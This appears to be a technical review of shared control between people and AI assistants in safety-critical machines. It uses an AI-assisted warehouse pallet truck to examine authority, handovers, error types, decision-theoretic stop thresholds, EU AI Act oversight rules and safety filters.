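# Sharing control between people and AI assistants in tasks where errors cause serious harm

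## What sharing control means and how an assistant can fail

Shared control is any arrangement in which a person and an automated system both influence a task while it is under way. Examples include a car that nudges its driver back into the lane and a surgical robot that damps the tremor in a surgeon's hand. The automated system, or assistant, may run on a learned AI model or a few fixed rules, and it may advise, act, or limit what the machine will do. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where engineers wanted a computer to work out what the operator of a space system was trying to do and act accordingly.

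Sharing control is hard when a wrong move can injure someone within seconds, because neither the person nor the assistant has much time to notice or correct the other's errors.

In a hypothetical example, a worker drives a pallet truck through a warehouse. The truck's AI assistant has cameras and can advise the worker, turn the wheel or apply the brake. The truck moves a little faster than a brisk walk, covering 2 metres for every second that the worker or the assistant spends deciding what to do.

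### Ways of dividing control

In the mildest arrangement, the assistant only gives advice. A speaker on the truck warns of a pedestrian behind the next rack, and the worker decides whether to brake. The worker holds all the authority, meaning the right and the technical power to decide which command the truck carries out. In a variant, the assistant proposes a move and waits for approval. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) models both by splitting an action into three steps. One party proposes it, the other evaluates it, and the machine then carries out the outcome of the evaluation. In the model, the result depends on how much attention the person can spare. If attention is low, a suggestion may lapse and trigger a fallback, which is a simple, trusted behaviour such as a controlled stop.

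Blending merges the two parties' commands into one. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the usual formula, a weighted average:

u = (1 − α) × u_person + α × u_assistant

The command that reaches the motors is u, and α is the assistant's share of it, from 0 (the worker drives alone) to 1 (the assistant drives alone). Suppose a fallen box lies in the middle of the aisle and α is 0.5. If the worker steers 10 degrees to the left and the assistant steers 10 degrees to the right, the blended command is 0 degrees, which causes a collision with the box even though either command alone would have avoided it.

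Many designers let α vary. According to Farhadi and colleagues, they commonly raise it as the assistant becomes more confident in its estimate of the person's goal. This works as long as confidence tracks accuracy. If the assistant is confident but wrong about where the worker wants to go, it gets the largest share of control when it should have little.

The formula also leaves out how the steering wheel connects to the road wheels. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of steering in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*. In coupled steering, a motor acts on the same mechanism that the driver holds. The driver feels the motor's push and can overpower it, and so keeps final authority, the power to prevail when person and assistant disagree. In steer-by-wire, no shaft joins the steering wheel to the road wheels, and the computer can have final authority over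 their angle. The weighted average strictly fits only steer-by-wire, and is closer to a mental picture for coupled steering. Two pallet trucks with equally strong assistants can therefore differ in whether the driver or the computer has final authority, which is the point that matters most in an emergency.

The worker and the assistant can avoid giving conflicting commands by each controlling a different part of the motion. For example, the worker steers and the assistant sets the speed. Some of the robots that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed divide control in a similar way, with the operator guiding the arm and the assistant aiming the camera. The two parties' actions can still combine badly, such as when the worker turns sharply at a speed that suited the straight aisle.

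*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) distinguishes sharing control, where both parties are active at the same time, from trading control, where they take turns. A handover is the passing of control from one party to the other. It is called a takeover when the person receives or seizes control, and the assistant's signal asking the person to do so is a takeover request. The time budget is the time between that request and the moment harm would occur if nobody acted.

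In *A topology of shared control systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that taking turns lets the person safely attend to something else in the meantime. But this holds only if the assistant can recognise every situation that needs a person, and do so with time to spare. Marcano and colleagues write that drivers normally trust the automation too much and fail to regain control at short notice. Taking turns can also fail because the worker believes the assistant is steering while the assistant's software lists the worker as the driver, so nobody steers. Abbink and colleagues hope that sharing control continuously would ease such problems, but they concede that solid evidence is lacking, because researchers, themselves included, have tested their systems in a "rather self-confirming" way.

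A safety filter leaves the worker in charge until a command would lead to an unsafe state, and then changes that command, whereas a plain veto only blocks it. The worker can turn, speed up and stop the truck at will, but the filter will not let it accelerate towards a person standing in the aisle. Changing the command is an override, because the filter replaces the other party's command without consent. The worker has final authority over all but the few commands that the filter overrides.

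Research covers these forms unevenly. Of 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024, Hagenow and colleagues listed 32 under input blending, 18 under filtering, 12 under traded control and 10 under divided control, with some papers in more than one group. Researchers also disagree about which forms count as shared control. Abbink and colleagues reserve the term for cases where a person and a robot work at the same time on a task that either could do alone in ideal conditions, and where both perceive and act. Their definition excludes warnings, decision support, handovers and stability control. It may suit someone designing a steering system, but it is too narrow for questions of safety, because a late warning or a botched handover can injure a pedestrian just as a bad steering command can.

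### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

People arguing about who should be in charge of the truck tend to confuse ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability means having the skill, information and time to do something. Authority means having permission to do it and a machine that responds to your commands. Control means actually doing it. Responsibility means having a duty to do it correctly and being to blame if it goes wrong.

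Authority includes permission to drive and, separately, permission to change who drives. A worker who may switch the assistant off at any moment has the second permission even while the assistant does all the steering. An assistant can have authority, but nobody can usefully blame it, so its share of the responsibility falls on the manufacturer, the firm that installed it and the employer who put it on the warehouse floor.

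In a sound design, nobody is responsible for more than they have authority over, and neither people nor machines have authority to do more than they can.

The order is easily broken. Suppose the assistant is driving the truck while the worker stands by as supervisor. Company rules make the worker responsible for the truck at all times, and a red button gives the worker authority to stop it. A colleague steps out from behind a rack, one metre ahead. At 2 metres per second, the truck covers that metre in half a second. Few people could see the colleague, realise that the assistant is not braking and hit the button in that time, and the truck would still need some distance to stop. The worker still has the responsibility and the authority but no longer has the ability to prevent the collision, and a stricter rule or a bigger button would not restore it.

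Designers sometimes deliberately accept a mismatch between ability and authority. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated cars and trucks, the automation could take over in an emergency when the driver had no time to react. The driver, though less able to handle the emergency, kept the right to take control back. The law at the time required that drivers always be able to override an intervention.

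### Scales of automation, and what they hide

Engineers have long tried to reduce the division of control to a number. The best-known attempt is Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, written for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the first level, the person does the whole job. At the fifth, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at the sixth, it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. The next few levels differ mainly in what the computer reports to the person afterwards, and at the tenth, the computer decides everything.

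Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the one ladder with four, one for each stage of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation, meaning how much of the task the assistant does, can then differ between stages. On the pallet truck, cameras might find and track every pedestrian while the worker does all the braking. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A worker who no longer looks for pedestrians has to check that the cameras are detecting them.

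The engineering body SAE International (2021) maintains a separate scale for road vehicles, with six levels from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full automation). Marcano and colleagues place a lane-departure warning, for example, at level 0, cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead at level 1, and the same cruise control combined with lane-centring at level 2. At levels 3 and 4, the vehicle can drive itself under specific circumstances.

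Emergency interventions fit this scale badly because it rates the ordinary division of work and leaves out the moments that decide whether anyone is harmed. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) allows crash-avoidance features on vehicles at any level. The superseded edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2016), excluded these features from the rating because they act only for a moment and do not change the driver's role. By that logic, a pallet truck with an emergency brake and no other automation would rank at level 0, even though the assistant completely overrides the worker for the half-second in which the brake acts.

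A single scale also hides who has final authority. Trucks with coupled steering and trucks with steer-by-wire could share a level, even though the worker has final authority in one and the computer has it in the other. Nor does a level show whether the worker is paying attention. In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) observe that real systems do not stay at one level, and that their success depends on when the person steps in and how engaged that person is. Jamieson and Skraaning, agreeing with an earlier critique by the human-factors researcher David Kaber, caution that models of levels and stages may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what observers see in real operations. They want research to move from artificial situations to the problems of working environments.

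### How an assistant fails

The assistant's errors can reach the truck's wheels in a different way under each form of shared control. Safety engineers can sort these errors using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures to control a process, whether or not a part has broken. Thomas (2013) lists its four types of hazardous command: a command that safety requires is not given, an unsafe command is given, a command that would otherwise be safe comes too early or too late, or a command stops too soon or lasts too long, as when the truck's brake releases while the truck is still rolling. Thomas (2020) includes human operators and automated controllers in the same analysis, so the worker's errors and the assistant's fall under the same headings. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to the most advanced AI models and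 looks for causes in the whole system around the model.

When a machine works with a person, misjudging what the person wants is a separate class of error. Thomas notes that accidents often occur when a controller's model of the process is incorrect, and an assistant also needs a model of the person's goal. Suppose a worker slows down and turns towards a bay to read a label, and the assistant takes this for parking and steers in. The cameras detected everything correctly and the steering was precise, but the assistant had inferred the wrong goal. Farhadi and colleagues write that poor inference leads to frustrating conflicts between person and machine, but in a narrow aisle with people in it, it could also lead to injury.

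The five classes look like this on the truck, each with one plausible set of circumstances:

| Error | What happens | Sign to the worker | Harm | Time left to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | The assistant swerves away from a shadow and towards a rack | The pull of the wheel | Damage, perhaps injury | Under a second |
| Missed action | The brake stays off as a pedestrian steps out | None | Injury | About a second |
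| Late action | The brake comes on after the last safe moment | An alarm, together with the brake | Injury at lower speed | None |
| Needless action | The truck stops hard for a loose plastic sheet | The stop itself | A fallen load, a delay | Plenty, once the truck stands still |
| Misread intention | The assistant parks when the worker wanted to read a label | A message on the display | Lost time | Several seconds |

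The danger of an error depends on whether the assistant warns the worker, as well as on the class of error. Suppose the camera lens fogs up 20 metres before a crossing. If the assistant sounds an alarm, the worker has ten seconds to take over, which should be ample for someone standing at the controls. If no alarm sounds, the worker may first learn of the problem at the crossing. An error without any warning from the assistant is called a silent failure. Silent failures do the most damage where there is over-reliance, which means that people follow or trust the assistant when it is wrong.

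Reversibility matters in a similar way. A worker who follows bad advice into the wrong aisle can back out, and a needless stop wastes only a few seconds unless the load slides off. But nobody can undo a collision with a pedestrian. The worst errors are silent, irreversible and less than a second from harm. Human supervision, however diligent, cannot prevent that harm, so protection for the pedestrian must be in place in the truck or the building before the shift begins.

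No single kind of evidence covers all these cases. Formal theory can show which division of authority is best under stated assumptions, but not whether a warehouse meets them. An engineering guarantee can rule out certain collisions, provided the truck and its surroundings behave as modeled. Controlled experiments can establish what causes people to catch or miss an error, but they often have few participants. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 41 had fewer than two participants, and the median among the larger studies was 10. Tests of AI models measure how often an assistant errs, but not whether a person would have noticed. Data from everyday use capture real harm, but fair comparison is difficult because users choose when to switch an assistant on. Accident investigations can reconstruct a failure second by second, but cannot establish how often such failures happen.

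## Theory of who should decide, and when

Formal theory treats the division of control as a choice under uncertainty. The person and the assistant can each be wrong, each kind of error causes some loss, and the best arrangement is the one with the lowest expected loss. Few warehouse operators know their losses and error rates exactly, so any figures for the pallet truck are illustrative.

### Acting on a small chance of danger

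Suppose the truck's assistant detects something in the aisle that may be a person. It can stop the truck or do nothing. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C_false the cost of a needless stop and C_harm the cost of a collision. To keep things simple, assume that a stop always prevents the collision and that a justified stop costs nothing. Stopping then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × C_harm. Stopping is cheaper when

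p > C_false / (C_false + C_harm)

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the assistant should stop the truck whenever the probability that someone is in the way exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore stop even if there is a 99.8% chance that nobody is there.

In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz set out how software could weigh expected losses and benefits to choose between acting, asking the user and doing nothing. On the truck, a question might carry a loss of 0.1 for taking the worker's attention. If the worker always answers correctly and in time, asking has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 0.01% and 90%. Asking can lose this advantage if the worker sometimes fails to answer. When p is 1%, stopping has an expected loss of 0.99. If one question in ten goes unanswered while the truck drives on, asking has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.01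 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.1, so the assistant should stop without asking.

A low threshold produces many needless stops when real hazards are rare. Suppose that in one passage out of 10,000, the worker has not noticed a pedestrian in the truck's path. The assistant detects 99% of these hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe passages. Over 10,000 passages, it stops the truck about once for a real pedestrian and 100 times needlessly. An alarm therefore means only about a 1% chance of danger, but that is ten times the threshold, so stopping is right on these costs. The needless stops cost 100 and missed pedestrians add an average of 10, for a total of 110, compared with 1,000 without the assistant.

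The answer depends on how much harm a needless stop does and how well the worker spots pedestrians. If loads slide off or the truck behind runs into this one, the harm may exceed 10, and the assistant should then not act on its own alarms. If workers learned to spot nine out of ten of the pedestrians they now miss, the danger when an alarm sounds would be just under 0.1%, and the stops would prevent about as much harm as they caused.

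People also react to false alarms. If the workers get tired of the needless stops and switch the assistant off for a tenth of their driving, the expected loss rises from 110 to 199. A less sensitive assistant might detect only 90% of hazards but give false alarms in just 0.1% of safe passages. Its needless stops would add 10 to the expected loss and its misses 100, for the same total of 110. The two assistants are equally good if both stay on, but the less sensitive one is much better if it is the only one the workers leave on. A designer who sets the threshold without considering how many false alarms the workers will tolerate may choose the wrong assistant.

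### The distance at which only the machine can help

The cost rule leaves out time. Suppose the truck is moving at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 m/s². Once the brakes are on, it needs 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. The worker takes 1.5 seconds to see a pedestrian, decide and brake, and the truck covers 3 metres in that time. The assistant takes 0.25 seconds, and the truck covers half a metre. The truck therefore needs 4 metres to stop if the worker brakes, and 1.5 metres if the assistant does.

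If the pedestrian is more than 4 metres away, either the operator or the assistant can prevent the collision. Between 1.5 and 4 metres, only the assistant can. Closer than that, neither can, but the assistant can still make the impact less severe. In the earlier example of a colleague who steps out one metre ahead, the assistant's braking would slow the truck to 1.4 metres per second before impact, halving its kinetic energy.

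A delay of 1.5 seconds is a reasonable guess for someone who is watching the aisle with a hand near the brake, but takeover times vary widely depending on what the person was doing before. Each extra second of delay adds 2 metres to the zone in which only the assistant can help. Driving more slowly shortens the zone. At 1 metre per second, it is half as long, because the worker needs 1.75 metres to stop and the assistant needs 0.5.

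The faster party can also decide later. An assistant that can only warn the worker must do so at least 4 metres from the pedestrian. If it can brake by itself, it can wait until 1.5 metres, which gives it another 1.25 seconds of camera footage to distinguish a person from a plastic sheet. Taking authority away from the worker can therefore reduce false alarms as well as misses.

### Whether the person must have the last word

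Many engineers hold that the human must have final authority over automation. The principle comes largely from aviation, where it is part of an approach called human-centred automation. It depends on several premises, and a weakness in any of them weakens the case for it.

One premise is that whoever is held responsible for an outcome must be able to determine it. This is sound, but it only requires authority and responsibility to match. Society could meet this requirement by giving the worker the final decision or by no longer blaming the worker for what the machine does.

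The principle also requires that the person understand the situation at least well enough to recognise the machine's mistakes. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, object that understanding can break down at three points. A distracted person may fail to notice something, may notice it but misjudge what it means, or may grasp the present situation but fail to foresee what comes next. (Sheridan is the co-author of the ten-level scale of automation.)

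Even a person who understands everything needs time to act, and the worker does not have that time between 1.5 and 4 metres. Finally, the person's overrides must correct more errors than they introduce. Whether they do is a factual question, and the answer will differ from one task to another. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that the principle is right in some contexts and wrong in others.

They support this with a probability model of two driving situations. In one, the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver does nothing. The computer judges whether the traffic is dangerous and then whether the driver is already braking. If it finds danger and no braking, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two judgements fail independently, so the chances of preventing an accident are products:

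- With a warning: P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer recognises that the driver is not braking) × P(driver brakes in response)
- With automatic braking: P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer recognises that the driver is not braking)

The last factor in the first line cannot exceed 1, so automatic braking is at least as effective as a warning, and more effective if drivers sometimes fail to respond. False alarms are equally likely either way, but a needless warning annoys drivers and erodes their trust, while needless braking may get the car hit from behind.

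In the other situation, the driver is about to change lanes and has not noticed a faster car approaching from behind. The computer infers the driver's intention, for example from more frequent glances in the side mirror, and checks whether the lane is free. It can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer, or ignore the driver's steering for a while. Inagaki and Sheridan call the stiffer wheel soft protection, because a driver who pushes harder can still change lanes. Ignoring the driver's steering is hard protection, which prevents the most accidents, for the same arithmetical reason as before. But if the computer wrongly judges that the lane is occupied, hard protection blocks a safe lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that such mistakes can become very rare, because engineers prefer false alarms to misses and no single threshold suits every driver.

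A defender of human authority can reply that the result follows from the model's structure, whatever the facts about drivers, because removing a factor that is at most 1 can never lower a product. The model also counts the accidents that an intervention prevents but not those it causes, such as when hard protection stops a driver from swerving around a child.

Suppose the truck's assistant judges both the aisle and the worker correctly 99% of the time, and there is again one danger in 10,000 passages. A needless warning has a cost of 0.1 and a needless stop a cost of 1. Automatic braking then has the lower expected cost only if workers respond in time to fewer than about 91% of justified warnings. Within 4 metres of a pedestrian, workers cannot respond in time, so the assistant should brake. At 20 metres an alert worker will nearly always respond, so a warning is better. The model supports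 giving the machine authority at short range, but not everywhere.

The assumption of independent errors is also questionable. Inagaki and Sheridan treat as negligible the case in which the computer wrongly detects both that the driver is about to change lanes and that the lane is occupied. If each error has a 1% probability and the two are independent, they occur together in 1 in 10,000 cases. If a single fault causes both, such as a bad camera or a software error, they could occur together in as many as 1 in 100.

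Giving people final authority also protects against a machine that keeps making the same mistake, like the Boeing 737 MAX software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. This may be the best argument for the principle. But it supports a right to overrule the machine over many seconds, which is compatible with letting the machine override the person for the first half-second.

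Drivers seem to make a similar distinction. In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, summarised by Inagaki and Sheridan, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake themselves. They were less willing to accept hard protection against a lane change, even though the simulated computer never made an error. Inagaki and Sheridan suspect that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resent it when a machine stops them from doing what they want. They suggest letting the driver take authority back when necessary, as soft protection does.

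A reasonable compromise on the pallet truck would be an emergency brake that the worker cannot cancel until the truck has stopped. The worker would then regain full control. This would work because a stationary truck is nearly always safe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers have no equally simple solution.

### The principle in European law

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic adopted a form of the principle that humans should be in control, requiring drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if this meant the human must always be in control, automatic braking would not be allowed.

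The principle's best-known legal form for AI is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. Organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has explained how to do this or who the person should be.

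Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives safety components in transport infrastructure and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses.

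The same regulation took machinery, including the pallet truck, out of the group of products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements will instead become part of the EU's separate law on machines. According to Ståhl and Romani's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), the Commission has until August 2028 to transfer them. Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver gets no warning, and there is no record that could later be used to work out what went wrong. They want responsibility to stay with those who design, make and deploy such machines.

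A right to override would not have helped that driver, because the assistant issued no command. Article 14 guarantees the overseer's authority to intervene, and good training can make the overseer somewhat better at it, but neither gives the overseer more time to act.

### Handover as a series of decisions

The discussion so far has covered who should decide at a single moment. In practice, control can change hands several times during a task, and a decision to ask for help affects what is possible a few seconds later.

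In 2002, Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe proposed planning changes of control in advance, using what they called transfer-of-control strategies. Each strategy is a conditional sequence of moves that either pass a decision to someone else or change the arrangements with the rest of the team, for instance to allow more time for the decision. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, write that these strategies take into account the quality of each party's decisions, the delays and the costs of coordination. They add that handing a problem to a person achieves nothing if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it.

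When the assistant on the truck sees an unclear shape 8 metres ahead, it might ask the worker about it and slow to 1 metre per second, then stop if no answer comes by the time the truck is 1.75 metres away. Slowing down gives the worker 6 seconds to react instead of the 2 available at full speed, and causes only a slight delay. This strategy is better than choosing once and for all between asking and stopping, because the assistant can still stop while it waits for an answer.

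*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents Flip-Team, an attempt to compute the best moment for each transfer of control. At every time step, either the person or the AI has control, but not both, and each can stay idle or ask for a transfer. If the person has control, it passes to the AI only when both agree. If the AI has control and does not offer to give it up, the person's attempt to take over succeeds with probability p, which here means the override probability and no longer the probability of danger.

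Person and AI share one aim, which is to minimise the total cost of poor control and of transfers. A transfer costs h for the person's part in it and a for the AI's. Let Δ be the expected future cost with the AI in control minus the expected future cost with the person in control, so that a large Δ favours the person. Banik and Hovakimyan state their conditions for matrices, but with ordinary numbers they come to this:

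| In control now | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Δ + h + a > 0 | The person keeps control |
| Person | Otherwise | Both agree to hand control to the AI |
| AI | Δ < h/p and Δ ≤ a/(1 − p) | The AI keeps control |
| AI | h/p ≤ Δ ≤ a/(1 − p) | The person tries to override |
| AI | Otherwise | Both agree to hand control to the person |

An attempt to override incurs a loss of h and succeeds with probability p, giving an average gain of p × Δ before that loss is subtracted. It is therefore worth making only if p × Δ is at least h, which means Δ must be at least h/p. The less likely the attempt is to succeed, the worse the AI must be doing to justify it. An agreed handover always succeeds but adds a further loss of a, so it is better than an override when (1 − p) × Δ exceeds a.

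An override can be the best choice only if p is at least h/(h + a). Banik and Hovakimyan use h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.6. If p is 0.7, the person should try to override when Δ is between 0.43 and 0.67. When Δ is higher, the person and the AI should agree on a handover. The threshold resembles the cost rule for emergency stops, but it includes only the costs of switching. The harm from a bad outcome is counted in Δ.

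The published conditions seem to be wrong for inattentive people. If p is 0.3, then a/(1 − p) is 0.29, so an agreed handover meets the conditions when Δ is 0.4. But that handover loses h + a = 0.5 and gains only 0.4, so the AI should keep control until Δ reaches 0.5.

The meaning of p is also unclear. Banik and Hovakimyan describe it as the person's inclination to intervene and propose estimating it from how often people do so. In their equations, however, p is the chance that an intervention succeeds once the person has decided to attempt it. A worker who is eager to intervene but too slow would have a high p by the first definition and a low p by the second, and only the second reflects the danger to the pedestrian.

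Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method only in simulation, without any people. The task was to bring a drone down to a set height. Two standard control programs stood in for the person and the AI, and the simulated person corrected errors faster but at greater cost. They set p by hand to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 at the end, and gave Flip-Team these values. Over 1,000 runs, Flip-Team's average cost was 40.5, which is 6% lower than the simulated person alone (43.2) and 11% lower than the AI alone (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which contradicts its own results.

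A simpler rule, which handed control to the person whenever the drone was too far off target, did worst, at 55.3. This is evidence that badly timed handovers can do more harm than good. But the task lasted only 3 seconds, and Flip-Team switched control 1.8 times on average. A real operator who needed 1.5 seconds to react would take half the task just to respond to one handover.

### Two judges who share a blind spot

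A person and an assistant who check each other should catch more errors than either would alone, but the benefit shrinks when they tend to miss the same things. Suppose a worker and an assistant each miss 5% of the pedestrians in a truck's path, and either can stop the truck. If their misses are unrelated, 0.25% of pedestrians, or one in 400, are missed by both. If a high rack hides the same pedestrians from both, that share can rise to as much as 5%, at which point the second check adds nothing.

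A similar problem arises when the person and the AI agree that there is danger. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which one patient in 1,000 has a disease. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease. Flags from both raise it to 83.1% if they rely on separate evidence. If both are responding to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second flag adds no information, and the chance is still 6.5%.

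Amin and colleagues then ask what happens when people overlook such overlap. In their model, the person and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity from a set of clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A perfectly rational person allows for the overlap and never does worse for having the AI. A person who treats the AI's estimate as independent counts the shared clues twice. That person's expected squared error is

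1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

Here τ_0 is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τ_H is the precision of the person's clues, and τ_A is the precision of the AI's clues. If all three equal 1, either party alone has an expected error of 0.50. With an overlap of 30%, using the AI lowers the person's expected error to 0.40. With an overlap of 80%, using the AI raises it to 0.51, so the person would do slightly better to ignore the AI, even though it is as accurate as they are.

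If the person already has less than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI helps. If the person has more than half, a weak AI does harm, and an AI becomes useful only once it is good enough. Above a higher limit (75% when prior knowledge and the person's clues are equally precise), whichever of the two is better should always decide alone. At any overlap, if the AI keeps improving while people keep double-counting the shared clues, the AI alone eventually outperforms the pair.

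This is theory, and nobody has yet measured λ for a driver or a surgeon. The model also has no deadline, and it penalises errors in proportion to their square, although some harms, such as a truck hitting someone, either happen or don't. Its practical lesson is still plausible. A second camera with the worker's view of the aisle adds little, but a sensor on the ceiling above the crossing can detect the pedestrian behind the rack. Amin and colleagues similarly recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss.

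### Responsibility without influence

If the assistant becomes much better than the person, a sensible person will follow its advice nearly every time. The person still has final authority but rarely makes a difference. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to measure how much influence is left. They define the person's share of causal responsibility as

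H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action the system finally takes, Y is everything the machine contributes, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The share is the fraction of the uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. If the worker always does what the assistant advises, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the worker's choices are unrelated to the advice, the share is 1.

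Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless, while a human operator makes the final decision on whether to fire. The operator is rational, knows how good the machine is and has separate information. The operator's share depends mostly on the ratio of the machine's sensitivity (its ability to tell targets from other objects) to the operator's. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive, the operator's share falls below 20%, and above three times it is close to 0. These results are the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only call it off.

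When operator and machine are equally good, the operator's share of the responsibility depends on their accuracy. It is 40% to 60% if both are accurate and 60% to 80% if both are poor, because a poor machine's advice is of little use. The share also rises when operator and machine weigh errors very differently. In one case, where the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator, this difference raised the share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

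The measure counts influence of any kind, so an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. Training people to disagree with an assistant in order to raise their share would therefore be a mistake. Douer and Meyer also leave out time, so their result overstates human control of the pallet truck. A worker may be as good as the assistant at recognising pedestrians and still have no influence once the truck is within 4 metres of one.

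Douer and Meyer argue that simply keeping a human in the loop can expose that person to blame for outcomes they did little to cause. This undermines the premise that people need final authority because they are responsible.

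## Safeguards that limit every command

A safeguard that checks every command before the truck carries it out works the same way whether the command came from the worker or the assistant, so it can protect the pedestrian even where nobody has settled which of the two should decide. Such safeguards range from a safety filter, which rests on a mathematical proof, to a switch that the worker has to hold down.

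### The safe set

The designer of a safety filter first lists the failure states, the situations that must never occur. For the pallet truck, one failure state is touching a pedestrian. The filter must block commands that cause a failure immediately. But a command that looks harmless now can also lead to a state from which nothing can prevent a later failure, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. A truck moving at 2 metres per second, half a metre from a pedestrian, has not hit anyone, but its brakes can no longer prevent the collision. The filter therefore has to keep the truck in the safe set, the states from which some available action can still avoid harm.

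Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain how to find that set. The designer chooses a margin l, usually the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in failure states and zero or more everywhere else. The safety value function V then gives the smallest margin that the machine will ever have if it acts as well as it can from now on:

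V(state) = maximum over all possible future commands of (minimum of l over all future times)

If V is zero or more, the state belongs to the safe set. If V is negative, no sequence of commands can prevent a failure.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing still, d metres ahead of the truck, and the truck cannot swerve. It moves at speed v, its brakes slow it by a = 2 m/s², and for now there are no delays. The best it can do is brake fully, which takes v²/(2a) metres, so the value function is

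h = d − v²/(2a)

At 2 metres per second, h is d − 1, so the edge of the safe set lies 1 metre from the pedestrian. At 1 metre per second, it lies 25 centimetres away.

For most machines, calculating V takes far more than one line of algebra. A computer usually does it on a grid of states, and the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. The race car in Wang and colleagues' example has five variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turning rate). With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 10 billion states, and a sixth variable would raise that to a trillion. Engineers therefore often train a neural network to approximate V, which works for more complicated machines but gives only an estimate of the safe set's boundary.

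### Two kinds of filter

The simplest filter does nothing while V is positive and switches to the fallback when V reaches zero. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) calls it a last-resort filter. It gives the worker as much freedom as safety allows, but it intervenes abruptly, at the last possible moment. It may also switch on and off rapidly if the worker keeps accelerating towards the edge of the safe set.

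A control barrier filter limits how fast the truck may use up its margin, h. The smaller h becomes, the more slowly it may shrink. In the simplest version, the rate of change of h must be at least −k × h, where the designer chooses k. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the worker asked for.

If u is the truck's acceleration, h changes at a rate of −v − v × u/a. With k set to 1 per second, the condition becomes

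u ≤ a(h − v)/v

For a truck moving at 2 metres per second, the two filters compare as follows:

| Distance to pedestrian | h | Last-resort filter | Control barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | No limit | May speed up by at most 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | No limit | May not speed up |
| 2 m | 1 m | No limit | Must brake by at least 1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 m | Must brake fully | Must brake fully |

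As long as h is not negative, the condition never requires more braking than the truck can produce. This makes h a valid barrier function.

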